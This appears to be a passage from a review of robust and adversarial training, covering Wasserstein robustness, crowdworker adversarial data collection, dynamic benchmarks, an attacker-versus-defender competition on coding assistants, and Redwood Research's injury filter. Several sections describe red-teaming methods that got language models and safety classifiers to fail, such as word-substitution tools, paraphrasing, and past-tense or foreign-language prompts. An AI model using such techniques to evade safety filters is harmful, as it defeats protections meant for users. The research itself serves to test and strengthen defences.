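| Condition | Ordinary training | PGD training | Learned variation |
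|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

The two comparison methods also had the level 2 labels, which makes the result more impressive. The classifier still worked in a blizzard, although $G$ was trained on only moderate snow.

Most of the benefit seems to come from $G$ rather than from searching for the worst case. Robey and colleagues also trained a version on random values of $\delta$ without selecting the hardest. In seven further tests of lighting and weather, it came within 2.5 points of the version that selects the hardest. A third version, which used gradient steps to search for the worst $\delta$, scored between 19 points below and 14 points above the selecting version.

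A learned model can also be reused on another dataset. Robey and colleagues learned a model of snow from ImageNet photographs and applied it to the traffic signs, which raised accuracy in snow from 52.0 to 62.2 per cent. The same training method reached 74.5 per cent when $G$ had learned from snowy traffic signs. The ImageNet model gave less than half that gain, presumably because its snow looks different from the snow in the traffic-sign pictures.

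### Whether the real shift lies inside the set

All of these methods assume that the set of distributions chosen in advance includes the deployment distribution. With transport distance, the developer has to choose the set's radius without knowing that distribution. Volpi and colleagues faced the same problem, so they could not use held-out data to choose their penalty on transport distance. They trained seven networks with different penalties and, for each test picture, used the answer of the most confident one. This rule of thumb can fail because a network can be confident and wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

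Theory has offered little help until recently. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most earlier guarantees require the radius to shrink to zero as data accumulate. Such a radius protects against an unrepresentative sample but not against a lasting change in the world. They bound the excess loss on the deployment distribution itself, meaning the loss above the lowest achievable there. For the unsquared distance, and leaving out terms that don't depend on the radius $r$, the bound is

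$$K\cdot\max(0,\,w-r)\;+\;\Lambda_r$$

Here $w$ is the size of the real shift, and $K$ is the fastest rate at which any available classifier's loss can rise as an input moves. The first term is the part of the shift that the set fails to cover. The second, $\Lambda_r$, is the most that any distribution in the set can raise the loss of the classifier that is best on the source, and it grows with the radius $r$. A larger radius therefore improves the bound only if $\Lambda_r$ is smaller than $Kr$, that is, if the best source classifier is less sensitive than the most sensitive one available.

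Li and colleagues find that DRO is a good choice if the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, because the developer can set the radius to that size. If the developer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, another method can do better. It fixes an acceptable loss instead of a radius and limits how fast the loss may rise above that level as the data move away from the training distribution.

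*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), a study of investment portfolios, proposes predicting the radius from data. It then corrects the prediction on separate calibration data so that the set is large enough in a chosen share of cases. This approach is sensible for markets, which have long records of past changes, but harder to apply to a classifier whose data has not yet undergone a real shift.

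A fixed penalty on moving the data is right for some radius, but it may be far from the best for the radius the developer wants. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) sets the radius directly and uses an approximation that is accurate when the radius is small. The method moves each picture in proportion to the steepness of its loss, and pictures that the network already gets wrong use up none of the allowed movement. It requires less smoothness than the method of Sinha and colleagues, but because it relies on an approximation, it does not certify robustness.

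Bai and colleagues used this to train robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench for up to 20 more epochs. The networks became more robust to attacks with a shared budget and kept their robustness to attacks with a fixed limit per picture. The improvement was smaller for networks that had already trained on 20 to 100 million generated pictures. Wasserstein training is currently a useful supplement to the methods that hold the CIFAR-10 records.

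### Shifts of another kind

A large radius does not help if the distance measure is unsuitable. Snow changes many pixels by a large amount, so in pixel distance an image of a sunny street is further from the same street in snow than from many copies of the image with meaningless noise added. A set of distributions large enough to include snow would also include all that noise, and the worst distribution in it would probably not look like weather.

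PGD training does not reliably protect against such changes. Robey and colleagues found it better than ordinary training in three of the seven tests of lighting and weather, and worse in the other four. It was also worse in eight of nine tests with borrowed models of variation. On the traffic signs without colour, it lowered the score by 14 points at the highest level.

Learned variation has the same weakness in another form, because $G$ contains only the changes in its training pictures. A classifier prepared for snow has no guarantee in fog. Even with the right kind of change, a learned model isn't always the best choice. On ImageNet pictures with artificial fog, Robey and colleagues reached 24.6 per cent, while AugMix, which mixes ready-made distortions without learning anything about fog, reached 29.1. (AugMix scored about 1 per cent on snow, contrast and brightness. With 50 classes that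 is below guessing, so something probably went wrong in those runs.)

The infinite cost of changing a label also excludes some shifts. It keeps the base rates fixed and assumes that a moved input still deserves its old label. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) uses a finite price $\kappa$ instead:

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|+\kappa\,\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\}$$

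The last factor is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. With $\kappa=2$ and a radius of 0.1, the set includes every distribution that changes up to 5 per cent of the labels and leaves the inputs unchanged. This allows for mislabelled data and modest changes in base rates, but a developer has to choose $\kappa$ as well as the radius.

### What a wide set costs

A developer who chooses a very large set of distributions when in doubt may end up with a useless classifier. Suppose half the inputs are dogs at +1 and half are cats at −1, and a classifier separates them at 0 without error. Let the radius of the set limit the average squared distance that inputs move. Moving one input to the boundary takes a squared distance of 1, so an attacker can cause errors on 30 per cent of inputs within a radius of 0.3, and on 80 per cent within a radius of 0.8. A classifier that always answers "dog" is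 wrong on 50 per cent at any radius. Training for the lowest worst-case error at 0.8 would therefore select it over the accurate classifier, even if the real data never moved.

Measured losses in accuracy are less extreme. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compares methods on real records whose distribution changes between training and testing. On the shifted data, a DRO method classified 92.5 per cent of cases correctly in a sepsis task and 96.1 per cent in an unemployment task, compared with 92.5 and 96.0 per cent for an ordinary neural network. The robust training made no noticeable difference to accuracy in either task.

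A variant that trains for whichever class has the highest loss, which amounts to covering every possible base rate, did worse than the ordinary network on the unemployment task. Its accuracy was 94.7 per cent on unshifted data and 92.6 per cent on shifted data, compared with 97.3 and 96.0 per cent for the ordinary network. Part of this gap is by design, because accuracy counts the common class most and the variant gives more weight to the rare one. But the actual shift was also evidently much milder than the worst case the variant was trained for.

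## People as generators: question answering and text inference

People can invent new kinds of adversarial examples, whereas each automated method is limited to certain kinds. A learned model of snow cannot produce fog, for instance, and gradient steps on pixels cannot produce a pun. Someone trying to mislead a language classifier can use an idiom, a double negative or arithmetic, and can think of something else if that fails. Around 2019, researchers began paying people to do this on a large scale, mostly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

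Most of the experiments concern two tasks. In natural language inference (NLI), the classifier takes a passage and a statement and predicts whether the passage implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. In question answering, the model takes a passage and a question and marks the words in the passage that answer the question. The answer can be any stretch of text in the passage rather than one of a few fixed classes, but developers can collect data for both tasks in the same way.

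### The loop between worker and model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected data in rounds, each of which went as follows:

1. A worker receives a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and writes a statement for which that label is correct.
2. The worker immediately sees the probability that the model gives each label. If the model chooses the right one, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.
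3. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label, and a third breaks any tie. The writer earns a bonus if they confirm it.
4. The researchers train a new model on everything collected so far, and workers attack that model in the next round.

For example, one passage explained that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are for hand-to-hand combat. A worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model classified this as implied by the passage. The check in step 3 protects label preservation, which image researchers usually assume when they perturb pixels.

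Three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples. The model made confirmed errors on 18.3 per cent of the statements in the first round, 8.1 per cent in the second and 8.6 per cent in the third, which included more varied passages. Part of this drop came from workers attacking BERT in the first round and RoBERTa, a stronger language model of the same type, in the other two.

Nie and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size by replacing 163,000 of 943,000 ordinary NLI examples with the adversarial ones. RoBERTa's accuracy on new adversarial examples rose from 48.0 to 73.3 per cent for the first round, from 24.8 to 42.4 for the second and from 31.1 to 40.5 for the third, where guessing would give 33. Its accuracy on the two ordinary benchmarks stayed at about 93 and 91 per cent.

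Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into Dynabench, a public web platform that initially covered NLI, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. They argue that the worst case matters much more than the average case for systems in critical settings. This is a reason to train on such data only on the assumption that the errors people find by fooling one model resemble the errors a classifier would make in use.

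Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that keeping only the examples one model gets wrong can remove whatever that model already does well, even if the task requires it. An arithmetic test made from the mistakes of a pupil who struggles only with division would contain only division questions. Bowman and Dahl were writing about test sets, where a new model can also score better than the old one just by making different mistakes, because the test excludes examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

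Some of the errors that workers exposed in Adversarial NLI were evidently specific to the model they attacked. After training on the first two rounds, RoBERTa got only 20.4 per cent of the third-round test right. BERT, with nearly the same training, got 33.4 per cent, although it is the weaker model on ordinary benchmarks.

### A randomised study of question answering

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether adversarial questions are better training data than ordinary ones. They randomly assigned workers to three groups. One tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a similar language model, and the third wrote questions without any model. In all, 741 people wrote questions.

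The groups worked from the same pool of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Everyone earned $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage. The two adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, which could double their pay. A model counted as fooled if its answer had an F1 score below 40 per cent, with precision and recall based on the words it shared with the correct answer. Answering "New York City" instead of "New York" scores 80 per cent, so it would not have counted as fooling the model. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded all of a writer's questions if at least 20 per cent of that writer's checked questions were wrong.

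Collecting the questions took seven months, cost about $50,000 and yielded more than 150,000 questions. Kaushik and colleagues then matched the datasets passage by passage. When three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, they put those three in one training set, three random questions by the same group in a second, and three random questions by the group without a model in a third. Each set had about 11,300 questions. This design separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding.

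For testing, they used three adversarial sets from Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, whose workers had fooled RoBERTa, BERT and an older network called BiDAF. They also used twelve outside datasets from a 2019 competition. The table gives the share of answers by RoBERTa that match the correct answer exactly, averaged over ten training runs:

| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions from the same group | Trained on ordinary questions |
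|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial:* fooled RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| Fooled BERT | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| Fooled BiDAF | 46.3% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| *Outside:* BioASQ | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| DuoRC | 31.4% | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| HotpotQA | 46.5% | 50.7% | 52.0% |
| Natural Questions | 41.6% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| RACE | 28.2% | 31.6% | 29.5% |
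| Relation Extraction | 67.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% |
| SearchQA | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| TextbookQA | 25.4% | 29.8% | 35.6% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training RoBERTa on questions that fooled BERT, rather than on ordinary questions, raised its score by 6 to 10 points on the adversarial sets but lowered it on 11 of the 12 outside sets, by an average of 7.3 points. The exception was DROP, whose creators had also asked workers to fool a model. Adding the 23,100 ordinary questions on which BERT had originally trained still left gains of 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points on the adversarial sets and losses on the same 11 outside sets.

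The middle column suggests that throwing away the questions BERT could answer caused most of the loss, and did more harm than asking people to write difficult ones, as one would expect from Bowman and Dahl's argument. Training on random questions from the adversarial group lowered scores on those 11 sets by only 2.6 points on average. It also gave better results than training on the fooling questions for all 12 outside sets and two of the three adversarial ones.

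The workers' choice of subject changed too. Of 1,130 ordinary questions held out from training, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". Of the same number of questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who". BERT was probably good at dates and names, so workers paid for each error had little reason to ask about them. In random samples of 100 questions from each group, 18 adversarial questions required numerical reasoning, compared with 7 ordinary ones. This difference may help explain the gain on DROP.

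BERT benefited less than RoBERTa. Training on the questions that had fooled it, without the original data, raised its score by 1.9 and 0.6 points on two of the three adversarial sets and lowered it by 5.0 on the third. These results varied widely between runs. BERT also scored lower on all 12 outside sets than it did when trained on ordinary questions.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked what would happen if the process continued for years. To approximate this in less time, they shrank the task to ten passages, on which a model could improve quickly, and ran 20 rounds of about a day each.

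The passages came from old books and covered science, biography, history and fiction. Workers wrote statements about them, and the classifier decided whether the passage implied each statement. There were again three groups. One worked without a model, one attacked the same RoBERTa model throughout, and one attacked a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, or 11,000 in total. Between 6,900 and 7,700 of each group's statements passed a check by at least three other workers.

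The researchers and five colleagues wrote a separate test set of 1,000 statements about the same ten passages. They tried to make the statements hard and varied, but did not write them to fool a model. After removing 21 statements that too many workers had labelled differently, they measured human accuracy at 93.2 per cent.

Training on ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds. Accuracy then levelled off with ordinary data but kept rising with adversarial data. After 20 rounds, the classifier trained on attacks against the updated model had the best accuracy, 84.4 per cent. It made 26 per cent fewer errors than the classifier trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79 per cent for the latter. Training on attacks against the unchanging model gave a result in between, and all three differences were statistically significant.

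An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, because workers took longer to write and check it. Wallace and colleagues still consider the adversarial data better value, since ordinary data had almost stopped helping by then. The statements written against the updated model were longer and more varied in wording. They were also harder to label from superficial cues alone. A classifier that saw only the statement, without the passage, guessed the label correctly 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for ordinary data.

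Part of the advantage was specific to RoBERTa. ALBERT, a different language model trained on the same data, reached 83.1 per cent accuracy with ordinary statements and 85.8 per cent with those written against the updated RoBERTa. This was a 16 per cent reduction in errors, compared with 26 per cent for RoBERTa. On two outside test sets with other passages, models trained on the three datasets did not differ noticeably from each other or from the model before any of this training.

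### How far the two studies agree

The results conflict less than they seem to. Kaushik and colleagues had about three training questions per passage, while Wallace and colleagues ended up with about 700 statements per passage. After only a few rounds of collection, ordinary data also produced better models in Wallace and colleagues' experiment. A small adversarial dataset may contain many kinds of difficulty but too few examples of each for a model to learn from, whereas a small ordinary dataset covers the common cases.

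Updating the model explains some of the remaining difference. A worker who finds a trick that fools a fixed model can keep using it, but if the model is updated, the trick stops earning bonuses and the worker has to look for another. Over the 20 rounds, workers fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate but the updated one less and less often. However, data from attacks on the fixed model also overtook ordinary data by the end, so updating is not essential for an advantage on this test.

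The choice of test set matters at least as much. Wallace and colleagues found their gain on new statements about passages that the classifier had trained on intensively. On other passages they found neither a gain nor a loss, which is closer to Kaushik and colleagues' result. Kaushik and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on new ordinary questions about passages from their own pool. It scored 67.9 per cent after training on fooling questions and 74.4 per cent after training on ordinary ones. This test favoured ordinary training because workers wrote the test questions under the same instructions as the ordinary training questions, whereas Wallace and colleagues' test set came from experts who had supplied none of the training data.

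The two studies support adversarial collection when the domain is narrow, the budget is large and there are many rounds. They give little reason to expect that a single round will help on unfamiliar text. It is unclear whether many rounds on thousands of passages would help there, because the studies differ in domain, budget, number of rounds and task all at once. Both also used language models much weaker than current ones.

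### A theory of repeated rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out how much repeated rounds can achieve under favourable conditions. They assume that at least one available classifier correctly labels the whole distribution of interest, $D$. Developers may not be able to find it, but for any training distribution they can find a classifier with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on that distribution. They also assume that workers can identify all of a classifier's errors on $D$ and supply unlimited examples of them, in the proportions in which they occur.

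Training starts on $D$ or similar data. After each round, the new training distribution mixes the starting data and the errors of every classifier so far, in equal parts. The final answer is a majority vote of all the classifiers.

If $\varepsilon$ were zero, three classifiers would be enough. Each would avoid all the errors of those before it, so no two would be wrong on the same input, and their majority vote would always be right.

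With a positive $\varepsilon$, the errors can overlap a little. Let $E_0$, $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the errors of the three classifiers, and suppose that the starting data are exactly $D$. Then $E_0$ has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The next classifier trains on a mixture that is half $D$ and half $E_0$. Its error on the mixture is at most $\varepsilon$, so it is wrong on at most a share $2\varepsilon$ of either half. The last classifier trains on three equal parts and is wrong on at most a share $3\varepsilon$ of each. This gives

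$$\Pr[E_0\cap E_1]\le 2\varepsilon^2,\qquad \Pr[E_0\cap E_2]\le 3\varepsilon^2,\qquad \Pr[E_1\cap E_2]\le 6\varepsilon^2$$

The majority vote is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong, so its error is at most $11\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent, three rounds reduce the error from 1 per cent to at most 0.11 per cent. If the starting data differ from $D$, the bound also includes a term that grows with the difference.

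More rounds do not guarantee a much lower error. Shirali and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently rich family of classifiers, the error can remain at $\varepsilon^2/8$ or above, whatever the number of rounds and the weights in the mixture and the vote. As the mixture grows, each part makes up less of it, so old errors can return. With 20 equal parts and an $\varepsilon$ of 5 per cent, a classifier could get one entire part wrong and still meet its target.

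"Three rounds" is not advice on when to stop. In the example, the two bounds are 0.11 and 0.00125 per cent, and later rounds might still achieve much of the reduction between them. A round in the theory also supplies unlimited data, while a round in the experiment by Wallace and colleagues supplied 550 statements, so their 20 rounds might correspond to only one or two theoretical ones. The lower bound describes an unlucky sequence of classifiers, which may not occur in practice.

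Shirali and colleagues tested this by simulating the process on CIFAR-10 and on SNLI, a standard NLI dataset. They kept only the examples that an initial network had classified correctly, so that an error of zero was possible. In place of workers, a program gave more weight to the examples the current classifier got wrong. On both datasets, the error of the majority vote levelled off above zero.

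Wrong or arguable labels make matters worse. Suppose that 4 per cent of texts are so ambiguous that their labels are effectively random, and that $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent. With two classes, every classifier mislabels about half of the ambiguous texts, which is 2 per cent of all texts. Its errors on the remaining texts amount to at most another 1 per cent of all texts. At least two thirds of the "errors" in the first round are therefore ambiguous texts, from which a classifier can learn nothing. Shirali and colleagues prove that such texts can remain a substantial share of the training data for a number of rounds proportional to the ambiguous share divided by $\varepsilon$.

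Ambiguity is common in these tasks. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 20 per cent of the examples in several NLI datasets are significantly ambiguous. In Bartolo and colleagues' question-answering data, at least one of three other people gave the same answer as the writer for 88.0 per cent of the questions that fooled BiDAF, but for only 82.6 per cent of those that fooled RoBERTa. Workers trying to fool a stronger model probably write more questions that are hard for people too. Discarding examples on which people disagree reduces the problem, but it also removes some that are difficult but valid.

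In theory, a more elaborate design can guarantee a lower error, proportional to $\varepsilon^3$. It runs three sequences of three rounds, starts each new sequence from data that include the errors of the earlier ones, and takes a majority vote of the three sequences' majority votes. This requires nine rounds and much more organisation.

### Which errors people find

The theory's least realistic assumption is that workers find errors in the proportions in which they occur. Real workers are paid by the error and look for the quickest ones. Even so, the examples they find can help train models other than the one they attacked. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on questions that had fooled the much weaker BiDAF, then tested it on questions that RoBERTa could not answer after ordinary training. It scored an F1 of 39.9 per cent, compared with 41.0 per cent when trained on questions that had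 fooled RoBERTa itself. However, performance on ordinary questions declined when the training questions came from attacks on stronger models.

Asking workers to edit real text may keep the data closer to ordinary language. On Dynabench, workers who edited a sentence from a real review until it fooled a sentiment classifier produced more varied sentences than those who wrote from scratch. Kaushik and colleagues suggest the same approach for questions.

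A language model can replace the workers, but it also has weaknesses. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compares people with a language model as attackers of a classifier that separates truthful from deceptive accounts. The language model was better and faster at making lies look truthful, but it almost completely failed to make truthful accounts look deceptive, so people did more damage overall. A classifier trained on the language model's attacks would learn to catch better lies but would see very few truthful accounts that it might wrongly flag.

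Adversarial training for chatbots has the same coverage problem. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) attributes poor generalisation partly to training on small, fixed sets of prompts, which leaves models open to attacks that put a request in the past tense or in another language.

### Synthetic questions that imitate the workers

Adversarial questions are expensive to collect, so in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), Bartolo and others trained a language model to write more of them. They trained it on 10,000 ordinary questions and the adversarial ones from *Beat the AI*. Another network picks likely answers from a Wikipedia passage, and the language model writes a question for each answer.

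In a sample of 30 questions, 28 were valid and two did not match their answers. To filter out such mistakes, six question-answering models answer each question. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays as it is. If fewer do but at least two agree, their shared answer becomes the new label. The researchers discard all other questions.

They first trained RoBERTa on about 315,000 synthetic questions and then on the ordinary and adversarial questions people had written. Compared with training on the human questions alone, this raised its F1 score by 2 to 5 points on the three adversarial test sets and improved results on 9 of the 12 outside datasets that Kaushik and colleagues also used. The human adversarial data was the same in both cases, so the gains evidently came from the synthetic questions.

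A randomised trial then measured how often new workers could fool each model. They received $0.20 per question and another $0.50 for each confirmed error:

| Training data for RoBERTa | Questions that fooled it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 20.7% |
| Plus human adversarial questions | 17.6% |
| Plus 315,000 synthetic questions | 8.8% |
| Plus another 1.5 million synthetic questions on other passages | 12.3% |

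Training on the synthetic questions halved the rate at which workers fooled the model. Adding 1.5 million more made it easier to fool again, although its scores on fixed test sets were about the same or slightly better. So scores on fixed test sets do not reliably predict how well a model will withstand live attacks.

The generator depends on what people have already found. With the best filtering, training only on synthetic questions gave an F1 score of 58.7 per cent on the questions that had fooled BERT, while training on human questions gave 65.3 per cent. The filter also removes any question on which all six models disagree, and some of these are presumably valid questions that no model can answer yet.

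### Competitions between teams

Bowman and Dahl object to adversarial test sets but think that competitions in which people attack several systems could be useful. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon organised for coding assistants. Five university teams built automated attackers, and five others defended a language model with 8 billion parameters. An attacker won a conversation if the defender wrote code with a security flaw or helped with a cyberattack. Every attacker met every defender 200 times in each of four tournaments, which produced 19,683 usable conversations in total.

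The organisers multiplied the attackers' success rate by a measure of how varied the wording of their successful attacks was, to discourage them from repeating one trick. They also wanted to discourage defenders from refusing everything, so they multiplied the defenders' success rate by the fourth power of their usefulness on ordinary tasks. A defender that kept 90 per cent of its usefulness lost about a third of its score.

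Goyal and colleagues then trained another model, Mistral 7B, on conversations in which the defender had behaved well. Its share of secure answers on a coding benchmark rose from 72.6 to 86.0 per cent, and the share of requests for help with cyberattacks that it refused rose from 57.1 to 73.9 per cent. They did not train a model on the same amount of ordinary safety data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the competition. Conversations by different teams were less alike than those by the same team, which suggests that having several attackers made the data more varied.

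The labels were often debatable. Three experts judged each conversation that didn't involve flawed code. Goyal and colleagues report the votes on 3,900 conversations. A majority decided that the attacker had won in 593 of them, and in 369 of those, one expert disagreed. This fits the theory of Shirali and colleagues, which predicts that ambiguous cases collect among a model's apparent errors.

Most attackers also found it easier to obtain flawed code than help with a cyberattack, and in the later tournaments they concentrated on flawed code. The diversity score did not prevent this because it compared wording, and attacks with the same aim can use very different words. Goyal and colleagues suggest scoring attackers by the harmonic mean of their success rates on the different kinds of failure. For success rates of 60 and 5 per cent, the harmonic mean is 9.2 per cent, compared with an ordinary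 mean of 32.5 per cent, so an attacker would gain most by working on the kind of failure it had neglected.

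## A filter for injuries in stories, and failures too rare to sample

In most crowdworker studies, people can fool the model fairly often. A safety filter may need to be far more reliable, because a single failure could be serious. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether adversarial training could make a filter that reliable. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they chose a story sentence in which somebody gets hurt.

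A language model fine-tuned on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters then scored the new sentence. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the language model wrote another, up to 100 times. A sentence counted as injurious if it introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed, or involved illness or death.

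### Three sources of attacks

The fixed dataset contained 166,210 snippets, each made up of three sentences and a continuation, which contractors had labelled. Because injuries are rare in ordinary stories, the researchers searched for likely ones, for instance by looking for "sliced" near a weapon but not near food. This raised the share of injuries to 10 per cent. They then added data from three kinds of attack, retraining the classifier after each:

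1. *Unaided people.* Contractors wrote snippets on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they thought it injurious and its score was below 5 per cent. This produced 1,492 training snippets.
2. *Machine paraphrases.* The language model GPT-3 reworded the contractors' snippets, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier let through. This produced 12,514.
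3. *People with a word-substitution tool.* The page highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. This produced 4,904.

The tool combines a gradient-based generator with a human one. It uses the classifier's own gradients, as projected gradient descent does, to show where a change will have the most effect, and a person makes sure that someone in the story is still injured.

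Contractors labelled all the attack data, and classed only 46 per cent of the snippets written by unaided people and 21 per cent of the paraphrases as injurious. The researchers had kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, which probably favoured those that had lost the injury in rewording. If they had copied the label "injurious" from each original to its paraphrases, most of those labels would have been wrong.

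Ziegler and colleagues compared a baseline classifier, trained only on the fixed dataset, with three others, one for each stage of added attacks. They kept the training set at 166,210 snippets by removing a random original snippet for every adversarial one they added, so any difference between the classifiers came from the kind of data and not the amount. Adversarial snippets made up about 11 per cent of the final classifier's training data.

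### Twice as long to find a failure

The researchers measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a new snippet that was injurious but passed the filter. The averages, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, were:

| Attack | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

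Adversarial training doubled the time in both cases. The final classifier also caught most of the snippets that had fooled earlier classifiers, while the snippets that fooled it also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often. Training had evidently removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten snippets per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. In the worst snippet that got past the baseline, a character had lost a hand, while in the worst that got past the final classifier, the new sentence only implied that a character's father had died. The sample was small and the scale subjective.

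The time attackers take to find a failure is a useful measure because it works even when failures are much too rare to turn up in random samples. But it depends on the attackers and their tools. The contractors tended to produce borderline cases, while the researchers, using other tactics with the same tool, found more blatant ones. At 26 minutes per failure, one person could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day. Constitutional Classifiers, discussed later, faced attackers with much larger rewards and more time.

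### Two misses in 2,447

To measure performance on ordinary data, Ziegler and colleagues collected another 100,033 snippets without searching for injuries. Contractors labelled 2,447 of them, or 2.4 per cent, as injurious.

The researchers set each classifier's threshold as low as they could without noticeably harming the stories. It ended up at a score of about 0.2 per cent, so the filter blocked a sentence on the slightest suspicion:

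| Training data | Injuries missed | False positive rate | Injuries per 100,000 filtered continuations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset only | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% | 3.0 (0–7.0) |
| + unaided people | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% | 4.9 (0–10.0) |
| + paraphrases | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% | 3.4 (0–8.0) |
| + people with the tool | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% | 2.2 (0–5.6) |

The right-hand column shows the estimated rate at which injuries would still get through if the language model kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one. Ziegler and colleagues think even these wide intervals are probably too narrow, because a handful of misses provides little evidence about kinds of miss absent from the test. The miss rate itself was 2 in 2,447, with an exact 95 per cent interval of about 0.01 to 0.30 per cent.

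With so few misses, the test could not have shown an improvement. Even if the final classifier had missed nothing, that would not have been convincing evidence of progress, because a classifier with a true miss rate of 2 in 2,447 would also miss nothing in about one such test in seven. To detect a halving of the miss rate four times out of five, the researchers would have needed about 45 misses by the baseline and 23 by the final classifier, if they tested the two on separate texts. At two misses per 100,000 snippets, that means more than two million labelled snippets for each classifier.

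The four classifiers also performed about equally well at higher thresholds, where there are more misses to compare. This suggests that adversarial training made little difference on ordinary stories and did no harm.

Most of the filter's reliability came from its low threshold. Even the baseline reduced the rate of injuries from 2.4 per cent to about 0.003 per cent. The low threshold also produced a false positive rate of about 25 per cent, so more than nine in ten blocked snippets were harmless. This is acceptable for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but a chatbot that turned away a quarter of all harmless questions would be of little use. When people compared the final system's story continuations with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no loss of quality.

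### The researchers' reassessment

Redwood Research had announced these results in a blog post. In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz, published a more critical account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which describes the earlier post's tone as too positive. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random stories or eliminated blatant failures. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a colleague of Ziegler's got the classifier to accept, with a score of 0.10 per cent, a continuation that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly".

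The team also found that the classifier had hardly learned from the attacks. With an ordinary threshold of 50 per cent, it labelled more than 99 per cent of the held-out snippets from the tool as harmless, although most described injuries. Ziegler suspects that much of the apparent gain in robustness came from recognising signs of the tool's output. A classifier that has learned to flag odd word choices will resist the same tool for longer, but may be no better at recognising injuries in normal prose.

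Ziegler does not consider the experiment a fair test of what adversarial training can do. The classifier was small, and the instructions rewarded contractors for low scores, which led them toward borderline injuries rather than blatant ones. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, whereas Wallace and colleagues got their best results by updating theirs after every round.

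### Three million samples for one in a million

Suppose a tester runs a filter on $n$ random texts and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{n}$$

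The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula for small medical trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the approximation to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The approximation is very accurate for large samples. With 1,000 texts, for example, it gives a limit of 0.3 per cent, and the exact limit is 0.2991 per cent.

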